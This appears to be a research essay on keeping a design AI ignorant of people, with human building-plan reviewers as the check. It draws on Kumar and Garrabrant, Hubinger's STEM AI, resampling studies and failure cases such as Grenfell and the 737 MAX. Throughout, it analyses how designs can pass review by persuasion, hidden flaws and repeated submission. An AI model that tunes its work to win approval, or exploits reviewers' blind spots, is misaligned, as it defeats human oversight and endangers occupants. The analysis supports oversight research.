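# Human plan reviewers as checkers for a design AI kept ignorant of people

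## A designer kept ignorant of people, and the reviewer who checks its work

Some proposals in AI safety research would build an AI system with extensive knowledge of the physical world and none of people. Such a system could design a protein, a bridge or a house, but would know nothing about the engineers who read its drawings, the officials who license the work or the families who move in. Proponents hope this ignorance will make the system bad at fooling people.

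Building a physical thing, though, usually requires permission, and the rules for getting it are about people and institutions. Someone other than the system has to know those rules. For buildings in the United States, this is already the job of the plan reviewer, usually a city employee, who reads the drawings before construction starts and either approves them or sends them back with a list of required changes.

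The designer is a hypothetical AI system that designs small apartment buildings. Its makers give it loads (the weight of floors and people, snow, wind, earthquakes), the properties of materials, the equations of heat flow, and geometry. They leave out the building code, the city and the staff of the permit office. The designer takes a site and a list of rooms and returns walls, floors, stairs and windows. The applicant is the firm that runs the designer and files its work with the city. The reviewer is the human plan reviewer or certifier who approves the submission or sends it back.

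The applicant, unlike the designer, is not kept ignorant of people. The *2021 Seattle Building Code* requires a licensed architect or structural engineer to prepare or directly supervise the construction documents for most work beyond small houses and minor jobs, and to seal each sheet. So at least one person who knows the city well handles the designer's output before the reviewer sees it, and the reviewer's reply before anything reaches the designer.

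### Why anyone would want the ignorance

The case for keeping a design AI ignorant of people comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), in which AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue for more work on AI systems that lack human models. A human model is any explicit or implicit representation inside a system that predicts how people judge or behave. A program that has learned to predict whether people will approve a proposal contains one.

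Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving something because it looks fine in the time available. A human model captures the judging procedure. A system that tries hard to satisfy that procedure may succeed without giving people what they wanted. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone aims at it.

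Their main example is an advanced AI system whose builders want it to design mass transit for a new city. The builders are not certain the system is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox, a closed test setting, on data for a made-up city, and then on data for stranger made-up cities. It produces sensible-looking transit plans, with arguments and metrics in their favour. The builders must then decide whether to run the system on the real city and build what it proposes.

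Kumar and Garrabrant think the reliability of human review depends heavily on whether the system models humans. If it does not, a transit plan that looks good most likely looks good because it is good, since the system had little besides the plan's merits to work from. If it does, the plan is partly designed to be good and partly fitted to human approval. Where these aims conflict, the builders should worry that the plan wins approval at the expense of quality. They cannot easily find out, because their test is itself human judgement.

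Some arithmetic with invented numbers gives a feel for the size of the effect. By Bayes' rule,

P(good | looks good) = P(looks good | good) × P(good) / P(looks good).

Suppose half of all designs are good, and nine in ten good designs look good to the checkers. If one in ten bad designs also looks good, the probability that a good-looking design is good is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If the system learns what checkers like, so that six in ten bad designs look good, the probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. The share of good designs and the checkers' diligence are the same in both cases, but in the second the checkers' approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good.

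Kumar and Garrabrant say the builders have lost an independent audit, meaning a check whose errors the checked system has had no chance to adapt to. They compare it to an exam. The score of a student who studies the material reflects knowledge of it, but if the student studies past papers instead, the score reflects skill at passing, and the higher it gets, the less it shows about how well the student knows the material. The human model helps the design AI pass review in the same way that past papers help the student pass the exam.

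A second argument is that any first attempt at a powerful system may contain mistakes, and a mistake is more worrying if the system has a good model of human psychology than if it has none. The system can use that model to work out which errors people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant say that modelling humans is very close to manipulating them in the space of possible designs.

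Kumar and Garrabrant ran no experiment, and they do not present their case as decisive. They also concede that even when a system has no human model, people who reject its flawed outputs and repair it will tend, over several versions, to end up with outputs that fool them. They call this outer-loop optimisation and judge it weaker than in-loop optimisation, where the pressure towards such outputs comes from the system's own training or search. The concession matters a great deal for plan review, because a plan reviewer's job is to reject flawed plans and send them back for repair.

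A year later, Hubinger (2020), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the idea more concrete in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, under the name STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect what a trained model represents internally, to confirm that it is not modelling anything outside those subjects. Hubinger expected such a model to be far less able to trick people than one with complex models of human behaviour. It could still be very useful, since those subjects include problems like protein folding.

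Hubinger acknowledges three weaknesses. A STEM AI pushed to the limit of its training objective would probably still acquire goals that set it against humans, so safety depends on keeping it short of that limit. The sandbox may also fail, because a model that considers only science problems could create other models that consider more. And a system that knows nothing about people cannot help align AI with them, which is one of the main uses researchers have in mind for advanced AI.

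The apartment designer resembles STEM AI on a more modest scale, but it is a harder case in one respect. Apartments, unlike proteins, are built for people to live in, so the designer may pick up some knowledge of people from the dimensions of a stair or a kitchen. Kumar and Garrabrant list such implicit human models among the difficulties of their own approach.

### Why the building code stays outside

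The designer could check its own work against part of the building code without harm. Many requirements can be stated as numbers, such as how wide a stair must be, how far an exterior wall must stand from the next building, and how large an opening a bedroom needs for escape. The applicant could give these to the designer as geometric limits, without the reasons for them. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly say that a system without human models needs people, or other systems that do not model people, to restate its tasks in human-independent terms.

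The rest of the code is harder to treat this way. The *2021 Seattle Building Code* defines "approved", in full, as "Acceptable to the building official." The building official is the director of a city department, or whoever the director authorises. The official may also modify a requirement in an individual case, or accept an alternative material or method if they find it at least equivalent in strength, fire resistance and so on. A system that could predict those findings would have a model of the official. The code also defines an "area of refuge" as a place where people who cannot use stairs can wait for instructions or help during an evacuation. That definition depends on assumptions about how people behave in a fire and who will come for them.

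A software trial in Seattle shows that practice can differ from the written rule. The city normally requires a topographic survey when a site has steep slopes, but one project on such a site involved work only inside an existing basement. The intake staff member consulted the geotechnical team, agreed that the slopes were irrelevant to the job, and waived the survey. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* (2026) records four waivers of the survey requirement among 29 applications. A designer would need to know about the geotechnical team, as well as soil, to predict these waivers.

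So the designer's makers give it the physics and perhaps a list of dimensions, and leave compliance to a human reviewer. The reviewer applies the building code, decides on exceptions, uses discretion where the code allows it, and makes the final decision.

### How plan review works

Seattle publishes a good deal about its procedure, which goes roughly as follows for the apartment building.

After the applicant uploads drawings and forms, the application first goes through intake screening. Staff of the Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections (SDCI) check mainly that the applicant has supplied every document this kind of project needs and that each document is complete. If the city does not answer within 28 days, the application counts as complete.

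Plan review itself comes next. Several teams read the drawings in parallel, including zoning, structure, energy and drainage. The small residential projects that Seattle studied were reviewed by about six teams on average, and a housing project may need more than 30 approvals from seven departments. Each team either approves the design or writes correction comments, which state what must change before approval. SDCI's software links each comment to the relevant spot in the drawings.

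The applicant waits until every team has finished, then answers each comment. An answer usually describes a change to the drawings, but SDCI's *How to Respond to Review Comments* also lets the applicant decline a change if they explain why with a code citation or documentation. The applicant draws a cloud or circle around everything that has changed and uploads the whole set again. SDCI aims to review corrected plans within two weeks. The marks help a busy reviewer find the changes, but presumably they also make the reviewer less likely to look at anything unmarked.

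The teams then approve or comment again, and the loop runs until all of them approve. The applicant pays the fees and the city issues the permit. Each cycle adds a month or more, according to the City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?*

The City of Seattle reports about 2.6 rounds of intake screening and 3.7 rounds of plan review for townhouses, single-family houses and backyard cottages. The median times, including days when the applicant had the plans, were 54.5 days for intake and 161 days for plan review. If all six teams checked the plans in every round, they would give about 22 separate verdicts on one project in plan review alone. The true number is probably lower, since a team that has approved the plans may not need to check them again. Apartment buildings fall under a more complicated code than these houses, so there is little reason to expect them to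 be approved faster.

Denver receives close to 1,000 permit applications a month and accepts roughly 38% of them without issue in the first round, according to Colorado Politics' *Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract*. Sequeira, in *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*, puts first-round acceptance at about 37%. At either rate, about 600 applications a month go back to the applicant at least once.

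Denver7's *Denver could turn to artificial intelligence for faster building permitting* reports that, according to city staff, the 37% figure covers a whole year and predates the new permitting office. Route Fifty's *Denver launches AI platform to boost permitting efficiency and housing development* (2026) gives a lower figure from a Denver official, who said in May 2026 that roughly 30% of reviews win approval in the first round and blamed much of the back-and-forth on blank fields and wrong data. Seattle reviewed thousands of its own correction letters and found that 50 to 70% of applications had arrived incomplete or incorrect, according to the City of Seattle's *Modernizing Seattle’s Permitting Process*. A first-round rejection is therefore weak evidence that the building would have been dangerous. Denver's rate does show that most applicants have to resubmit, which is when a design can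 start to adapt to its reviewer.

Acceptance rates also change for reasons that have little to do with the quality of buildings. Seattle's drainage reviewers once approved about 1% of first submissions. That share rose above 20% after the team improved its processes and its guides for applicants. Some applicants may have designed better drains, but many had probably just learned what the reviewers wanted to see on the page. Denver hopes to reach 80% with the help of CivCheck, a commercial tool that checks an application before the city sees it. CivCheck is an early example of a surrogate reviewer, which is software that predicts what a human reviewer will flag. An applicant or a city can use it before consulting a human reviewer or instead of consulting one.

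### What approval is worth

A permit is weaker evidence of compliance than it may appear, and Seattle's code reflects this. The plans examiner (the code's name for the reviewer) must require corrections where the documents break the rules "to the best of the plans examiner's knowledge". The owner and the owner's agents remain responsible for compliance. A permit does not count as approval of any violation in the drawings, and the city may demand a correction after issuing it. An inspector later visits the site, but mostly to compare the work with the approved drawings, so a mistake in those drawings may well end up in the finished building. The city also disclaims liability for what its staff miss.

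The law allows for some false approvals, meaning approvals of designs that break a requirement or are unsafe. A few will happen by chance, because reviewers get tired and codes are long. It would be more troubling if the process favoured them. A process that keeps approved designs tends to favour whatever wins approval, sound or not, and this tendency is called selection pressure. Fixing the building wins approval, so the pressure often favours sound designs, but two other things also win approval.

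One is to persuade, which here means to win approval through how a submission is presented. Suppose the reviewer comments that a bedroom's escape window opens too narrowly for an adult to climb through. The applicant leaves the window as it is and sends back twelve pages of the designer's heat and smoke calculations to justify the opening. None of them address whether an adult can fit through it. But the reviewer has a two-week target and many other files, and the document seems to show careful thought about fire, so the reviewer approves the window.

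The other is to exploit, which means winning approval because a flaw lies where the reviewer does not look or cannot see, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose the designer lines the inside of a brick wall with thick insulation to save heat. The brick now stays colder and wetter through the winter, and the ends of the timber joists that rest in it slowly rot. The energy reviewer checks the insulation and finds it generous. The structural reviewer assumes the joists are dry and finds them strong enough. Neither is responsible for checking how the insulation affects the joists. The designer has no representation of the defect either, because its makers included heat flow in its model but left out moisture.

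Keeping the designer ignorant of people should help more with the escape window than with the joists. A system that knows what impresses reviewers can more easily produce a document that impresses them, whereas the rotting joists resulted from ordinary engineering and a gap between two teams. Repeated review might still favour either problem. If the applicant tries several kinds of supporting document and keeps the kind that works, the submissions will grow more persuasive even though the designer has learned nothing about people.

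Anyone who would pair such a designer with human reviewers faces two questions. Does plan review, as cities run it, create selection pressure towards designs that persuade or exploit? If it does, is the pressure strong enough to defeat the purpose of keeping the designer ignorant? In the arithmetic above, ignorance was worth the difference between 60% and 90%. A city could live with pressure that lowered the 90% to 87%, but if the pressure lowered it to 60%, the designer's makers would have accepted the drawbacks of ignorance without gaining any assurance from it.

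## What human reviewers catch, what they miss, and how applicants have used the gaps

Plan review can favour a flaw only if reviewers miss it. How strongly it favours flaws therefore depends on how much reviewers miss and whether different reviewers tend to miss the same things.

The reviewer of the apartment building works from drawings, structural and energy calculations, and certificates for products such as cladding and fire doors. The calculations cover the loads and construction stages that the applicant's engineer chose to analyse. The certificates are based on tests that the manufacturer submitted, and the reviewer cannot see any it withheld. Reviewers can ask for more, but they usually do so only when something in the file makes them suspicious.

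### How much reviewers miss

The nearest thing to a controlled experiment on plan review was a by-product of a plan to test software. AutoCodes was a joint project of Fiatech, a construction technology consortium, and the International Code Council, which publishes the model building codes that most American communities use. Its members wanted to compare compliance software with human reviewers, so they sent the same 137 sheets of drawings for a Target store to 13 jurisdictions, including Philadelphia, Houston and San Jose. They asked each to check only access and egress, meaning how people get in and out. Those rules mostly concern clearances and distances, so they should leave little to opinion.

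According to ENR, a construction trade magazine, one jurisdiction raised a single issue, another raised 43, and the rest were spread across the range between them. The project team concluded that "[r]eview inconsistency is the norm, not the exception," as reported in the International Code Council's *Code Council, Fiatech Partner to Complete First Phase of Automated Code Checking* (2012).

These numbers measure disagreement, not error. Some of the 43 issues may have been needless, and one city may combine several problems in one comment. Local versions of the code may explain part of the difference, though Target had complained of erratic results even within a single jurisdiction. But unless nearly all 43 issues were needless, the jurisdiction that raised only one issue missed many real problems.

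ENR's *Minutes, Not Hours* reports that the software also found a ramp that was too short, which every human checker had missed. If each of the 13 jurisdictions had an even chance of noticing the ramp, independently of the others, the probability that all 13 would miss it is 1 in 8,192. Even if each had only a one-in-five chance, the probability is about 5%. So either the ramp was very hard to spot in flat drawings, or reviewers share blind spots. One ramp is weak evidence, since a large store has hundreds of features and people tend to report the most striking miss. But if reviewers do share blind spots, adding a second reviewer would do little to catch the flaws they all tend to miss.

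The manual checks usually took four or five hours, or about two minutes a sheet for one narrow part of the code, although many of the sheets presumably had nothing to do with exits. The software took about a minute and kept a log of everything it checked. Human reviewers leave no such record, so if one makes no comment on a ramp, nobody can tell afterwards whether they measured it or never looked. Bill Gould, the committee member who made this point, worked for a vendor of plan review software. But the software also failed a mechanical room for breaking the standards for public spaces, because nobody had labelled the room in the model. A human reviewer would probably have recognized it.

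In Seattle's trial of the pre-screening tool CivCheck, city reviewers checked 57 residential applications in the normal way and then looked at the software's results for the same plans. The City of Seattle found that the reviewers' decisions matched the software's results in 91.7% of 1,262 individual checks. In 6.4% of checks, or about 81, the reviewers required a correction where the software had passed the plans, so people evidently catch things that software does not. In the other 1.9%, or about 24 checks, the software reported a failure and the reviewers approved. The city counted those as unnecessary flags, and most of them may have been. But the city treated the reviewer's decision as correct, so the trial could not have uncovered a reviewer's mistake.

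Neither trial gives a rate of false approvals in plan review. Much richer data exist for patent examination, which is similar work. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office reads an application and decides whether the invention deserves a patent. Frakes and Wasserman, two law professors, explain that examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application and that the law presumes an application complies when it arrives. An examiner who runs out of time without finding a reason to refuse is therefore likely to grant the patent. Plan review probably works in much the same way, since a reviewer with no comments approves the drawings.

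Earlier researchers had noticed that more experienced examiners grant more patents. According to the patent law blog Written Description (2014), they also had some evidence that this was not only because of which examiners stay in the job. Each promotion cuts an examiner's hours per application by 10 to 15%, and the most senior examiners get about half as long as the most junior, which may be one reason they grant more patents.

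Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. Comparing each examiner with their own earlier record separates the effect of having less time from differences in leniency between examiners. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the extra patents were of below-average quality.

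In data on 1.4 million applications, senior patent examiners (pay grade GS-14) had a grant rate 29% higher than junior ones (GS-7), according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). The two professors estimate that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. For example, if the office granted 70 of every 100 applications (an invented figure), doubling the time would result in 19 fewer patents, a drop of about 27%.

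Some of those 19 might be good patents that a slower examiner would wrongly refuse. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time get the answer right on average. A promotion also brings more experience and standing, so hours may not explain the whole change. And a plan reviewer may well take more care over a fire exit than an examiner takes over a doubtful patent. Even so, time limits probably affect building departments too. SDCI has a two-week target for reviewing corrected plans, which applies when the reviewer has already seen the project at least once.

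### Gaps that applicants have used

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people in 2017. The public inquiry found that the flames spread so fast mainly because of the cladding, which was made of panels with a polyethylene core between two thin sheets of aluminium. The manufacturer, Arconic, sold the panels as Reynobond 55 PE.

Arconic marketed the panels in Britain with a certificate from the British Board of Agrément, which certifies construction products. In April 2014 it sent the certificate to Harley, the cladding contractor, specifically to support the panels' use on Grenfell Tower, and Harley passed it on to the main contractor and the architects. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), manufacturers used such certificates to give customers a form of independent assurance, and by then the certificates had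 also become a powerful marketing tool. Few customers would have had reason to question one.

Arconic had a history of relying on certificates that did not cover the product it was selling. In 1997 a British laboratory had tested an older panel, Reynobond 160 PE, and the results were good enough for Class 0, a British fire rating. Reynobond 55 PE had a different core and different coatings. In July 2006 Arconic's UK sales representative, Colin Southgate, told senior colleagues that the 1997 certificate did not cover the newer panel with either of two coatings. He also admitted that the company had supplied certificates that did not apply to the products on sale, to see whether they would satisfy customers. Arconic then arranged tests on two other panels, but the inquiry found no evidence that it arranged any on Reynobond 55 PE. Arconic already had the results of French tests on that panel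 from December 2004, and the inquiry concluded that they made clear how the panel would react to fire.

The laboratory's 1997 report expressly limited its results to the specimens tested. Anyone who used the certificate for one panel to sell a similar one was counting on the customer not to compare the certificate with the product, whether from trust or lack of time.

Boeing, the applicant for the 737 MAX, had far more influence over the review itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new software that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions.

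*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, found that in June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to the minutes, emphasising that MCAS was a new function might increase the certification and training burden. Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have drawn more scrutiny from the FAA. These choices were persuasion in the sense used here, because the software was the same under either description.

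Boeing withheld information too. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and found the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the tail at low speed. Hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The investigators could not say whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

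Some of the people who checked Boeing's work were Boeing employees. The FAA lets certain company staff, known as authorised representatives, judge compliance on its behalf. Four of them knew about the ten-second test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. Cities may not let applicants' staff approve drawings this freely, but the example shows how much an applicant can gain from influencing the reviewer instead of improving the design.

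Later findings complicate the story of concealment. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process's limitations still led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times during recertification, when the aircraft was already notorious.

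### Flaws that needed no help

On 15 March 2018 a half-built pedestrian bridge at Florida International University fell onto a busy road in Miami and killed six people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the collapse to errors that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, made in its calculations for the joint where a diagonal member and an upright met the deck. Florida's rules required an outside firm to verify the design. That firm, Louis Berger, built its own model in different software and certified that the plans complied.

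The NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (2019) explains how the error got through review. Louis Berger modelled the finished bridge as one structure and calculated the forces within its members. It did not analyse the joints or the stages of construction, and the bridge failed at a joint during construction. The reviewing engineer told investigators about suggesting an analysis of the joints at the start, but said the budget and schedule did not allow for it. Louis Berger had cut its fee from $110,000 to $61,000 and its schedule from ten weeks to seven after FIGG received lower bids from competitors.

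The state's own checks did not help. Because of a technical error, its transport department listed Louis Berger online as qualified for complex concrete bridges, even though it had rejected the firm's application for that category in 2013. When the department checked the quality of the review in November 2017, it asked for the proposal, the comments and the signed certificates. FIGG sent them the same day, and the department acknowledged receipt. Such paperwork can confirm that a review took place, but it would not have led anyone to the joint.

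The bridge was better evidence than the plans. A crack appeared at the joint when workers removed the temporary supports, and the damage grew sharply after they released the tension in the diagonal member. The NTSB concluded that the rapid cracking should have alerted FIGG and the builder. Louis Berger had certified the design months earlier.

Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that FIGG knew of its error, let alone placed it where the reviewer would not look. An AI designer that had never heard of reviewers could have made the same mistake and received the same certificate. The haggling over the fee did require people, but it only left more of the design unchecked and did not cause the flaw.

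Besides the concealment, the 737 MAX had weaknesses of this kind. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a single faulty part could set it off. A designer ignorant of people could make or find that engineering error. Boeing also assumed that pilots, most of whom did not know that MCAS existed, would cope if it went wrong. A designer without a human model could not have tested that assumption or noticed that it was making one. In a block of flats, the equivalent might be a heavy, airtight door that saves heat but that an elderly tenant cannot pull open. The designer's ignorance makes this kind of problem worse, and the reviewer is the main protection against it.

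The way a reviewing body divides its work can also leave a gap. The FAA offices responsible for new systems on the aircraft communicated poorly with one another, much like the energy and structural reviewers who each pass half of the rotting joist. AVweb also quotes the inspector general's finding that FAA guidance did not adequately address new technologies in existing aircraft models. Reviewers may give a new part in a familiar design only the scrutiny they would give the familiar design. An AI designer could easily produce such a design unintentionally, such as an apartment building that looks ordinary on the drawings except for an unusual layer inside the wall.

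Rules can also be lenient. In the European fire test that Arconic's panels went through in 2004, a laboratory burned at least three specimens and averaged the results. If the average failed the standard, the laboratory could test two more, discard the highest and lowest results, and average the remaining three. Because these extra tests were allowed only after a failure, they could only help a panel pass.

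### Which gaps stay open to an ignorant designer

The cases sort fairly cleanly by what someone had to know about people or institutions.

| What got past review, or could | Case | Knowledge of people it required | Open to the designer alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new system described as part of an old one | 737 MAX | Which descriptions bring extra scrutiny | No |
| A bad test result kept from the regulator | 737 MAX | How the regulator would react to it | Not on purpose |
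| A certificate for a different product | Arconic panels | How closely customers read certificates | No |
| A design sent to a lenient or hurried reviewer | Patents, AutoCodes | Which reviewers are lenient, if the choice is deliberate | Only by luck |
| A false assumption about how users will react | 737 MAX | None, and ignorance makes it likelier | Yes |
| A weak joint outside the reviewer's model | Miami bridge | None | Yes |
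| A ramp that is too short | AutoCodes | None | Yes |

The "No" in the last column applies only to the designer. The applicant can still do everything Boeing did. Keeping the designer ignorant does not stop the firm from describing a strange wall as a standard one, but it may limit how well the firm can mislead reviewers. Boeing's staff knew about the ten-second test, so they had something definite to withhold. A firm that files an AI system's work may not know where the weak points are, in which case it cannot deliberately hide them.

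The designer can still leave out calculations by accident, as with the moisture in the brick wall. To the reviewer, a file that lacks those calculations looks the same as one from which somebody has removed unfavorable results. A reviewer who suspects dishonesty might question the people involved or check their records, but neither would find a calculation that nobody did.

The gaps still open to an AI ignorant of people are mostly physical. They lie in joints, materials and construction stages that reviewers do not model, in features that reviewers tend to overlook, and in the ways people will use the building. The Miami bridge and the 737 MAX show that such gaps can be deadly, but investigators studied them because they failed, so we can't tell from them how common such gaps are. AutoCodes, by contrast, did not start from a disaster, and it found a missed ramp in an ordinary shop.

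The design AI lacks the knowledge to choose a lenient reviewer on purpose. But a firm that files the same flawed design in 13 cities will tend to get its first approval from a lenient reviewer, even if nobody at the firm knows in advance which reviewers are lenient.

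## How repeated review can favour hidden flaws when the designer knows nothing of reviewers

Suppose a firm files one flawed design in 13 cities, and each city independently has a one-in-ten chance of missing the flaw. The chance that at least one city approves the design is 1 − 0.9^13, or about 75%. However, the extra tries may do no harm if the firm files a completely new design after each refusal.

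The difference is easy to calculate for an invented city where 30% of designs carry a hidden violation and the reviewer passes 90% of sound designs and 10% of flawed ones. The reviewer says only yes or no. Because these rates are made up, the results show how repetition works but don't estimate how many flawed buildings a real city approves.

### A new design after every refusal

The first case is one submission per project. Out of 100 designs, 70 are sound, and 63 of those pass. The other 30 are flawed, and 3 of those pass. So 3 of the 66 approved designs, or 4.5%, are flawed.

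If the firm can try again after a refusal and the designer starts from scratch each time, every new design has the same 30% chance of a flaw. The share of projects that win approval rises from 66% within one try to 88% within two and 96% within three, but the flawed share of approved designs stays at 4.5%. Each try has a 63% chance of producing a sound design that the reviewer approves, a 3% chance of producing a flawed design that the reviewer approves, and a 34% chance of ending in refusal. An approved design is therefore 21 times as likely to be sound as flawed, whichever try produced it.

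Machine learning researchers use the same procedure when they let a language model produce answers until a checker accepts one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a general formula. Let a be the probability that an answer is right and the checker accepts it, and s the probability that the checker accepts it at all. The probability of ending up with a right answer within N tries is

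S_N = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The last factor, the probability that the checker accepts something within N tries, approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor, a/s, does not depend on N. In the invented city it is 0.63/0.66, so the success rate cannot exceed 95.5%, however many tries are allowed.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, treat this ceiling as bad news. Some researchers had hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed the tests, but the ceiling rules that out when the tests let through too many wrong programs. For plan review it is mildly good news, because extra tries do not make an approval less trustworthy. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives a similar formula for maths problems, in which the share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on the model's ability and how often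 the checker passes wrong answers, but not on the number of samples.

A better designer should therefore help, but less so if its mistakes are also subtler, as they may be. If only 10% of designs were flawed, the flawed share of approvals would fall from 4.5% to 1.2%. Iyengar compared 17 language models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems whose original tests miss some errors that a longer set of tests finds. Wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests 1.5% of the time, compared with 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. If the better designer's flaws got past the reviewer 30% of the time, the flawed share of approvals would fall only to 3.6%.

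### The same flaw in every version

The reassuring result assumes that each new design has a fresh chance of being sound, which is false when the flaw comes from the designer. The apartment designer's model leaves out moisture, so every thickly insulated brick wall it draws will rot the joists. Asking for another version may change the floor plan, but not the wall. Ignorance of people can also cause recurring flaws. A designer that does not know how hard an elderly tenant can pull will get the heavy door right only by luck.

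Suppose instead that 30% of projects have a flaw that recurs in every version. Each reading still has a one-in-ten chance of missing it, and the firm may try ten times. A flawed project fails only if the reviewer catches the flaw all ten times, and the probability of that is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The other 65% or so pass. Nearly all the sound projects also pass, so out of 100 projects the city approves about 70 sound ones and between 19 and 20 flawed ones, which means about 22% of approved projects are flawed.

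Of the 100 projects, the reviewer approves 63 sound ones and 3 flawed ones in the first round, as before. That leaves 7 sound projects and 27 flawed ones in the queue. In the second round, the reviewer approves about 6 more sound projects and 3 more flawed ones. By the third round, four out of five new approvals are flawed, because most of the sound projects have left the queue and the extra tries go mainly to flawed ones. When the designer starts afresh each time instead, each refused flawed design is replaced by one that is probably sound, and the mix in the queue never gets worse.

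Stroebl and colleagues observed this in programming. They generated 200 programs for each HumanEval problem and found that as they allowed more attempts, a growing share of the accepted programs were wrong, even though each attempt was independent of the last. This happened because the models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and wrong programs were more likely to be accepted on the hard problems that remained.

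Iyengar's figures show that failures can cluster strongly on certain problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves the average problem in a maths benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model, Gemma-7B, has limited benefit because the two tend to fail on the same problems (their success rates correlate at 0.80). A firm that replaces one design AI with another may likewise keep the flaw, especially if both learned from the same engineering texts.

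Extra tries can therefore do more harm than good, even if they are free. When Stroebl and colleagues counted accepting a wrong program as four times as bad as accepting a right one was good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. With the same weights, the invented city should allow just one try at a recurring flaw, because the second round brings 6.3 in benefit from sound projects and 10.8 in harm from flawed ones.

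Repeated review can reduce trust in an approval about as much as a human model might. In the earlier arithmetic, a system that had learned what checkers like reduced the chance that an approved design was good from 90% to 60%. If half of all projects are sound, as in that example, and the invented city's reviewer checks them, an approved project is 90% likely to be sound with one try. That chance falls to 61% with ten tries at a recurring flaw, even though the designer has no human model.

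That comparison assumes that each reading is independent of the others, which may be wrong. A 10% miss rate could mean that any flaw has a one in ten chance of slipping through, because the reviewer is tired or a different person has the file. It could also mean that one flaw in ten is of a kind reviewers never catch, and that they always catch the rest. In that case, repeated tries don't help flawed projects get approved. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Suppose one flaw in six is well hidden and passes half the time, while the others pass one time in fifty, so that the average miss rate is still 10%. The flawed share of approved projects then depends on the number of tries as follows.

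| Tries allowed | New design each time | Flaw recurs, every flaw equally easy to miss | Flaw recurs, one flaw in six well hidden | Flaw recurs, reviewers always or never catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 7.6% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 12.8% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 21.8% | 12.0% | 4.1% |
| No limit | 4.5% | 30% | 30% | 4.1% |

With no limit on tries, any flaw that has some chance of passing review eventually passes. The approved projects are then as flawed as the submitted ones, and the review has only delayed them.

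Iyengar measured how much verdicts vary for a panel of eight language models judging answers to maths problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On hard science questions, however, the extra verdicts cut wrong acceptances by a quarter. How far judges share blind spots evidently depends on the material. For plan review, there is little evidence beyond AutoCodes, whose results are mixed. The jurisdictions disagreed widely, but all of them missed the same ramp.

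The example with well-hidden flaws also shows selection pressure in a single round. Well-hidden flaws make up 17% of all flaws before review and 83% of the flaws in approved projects after one reading. The share rises because the reviewer removes most of the visible flaws. Nobody hides anything, and the designer makes no more hidden flaws than before.

### Keeping the design that scores best

A reviewer may also rank designs instead of passing or failing them. Cities do not normally do this, but a firm could have its designer produce ten layouts and file the one an in-house checker likes best. Machine learning researchers call this best-of-n.

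Suppose each design has a true quality V, and the checker scores it V + X, where X is the checker's error. Assume quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning design scores about 2.18 above average. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes about 1.09 of that lead on average. The winner is therefore better than average by only half as much as its score suggests, and the rest is checker error, including faults that happen to lie where the checker does not look.

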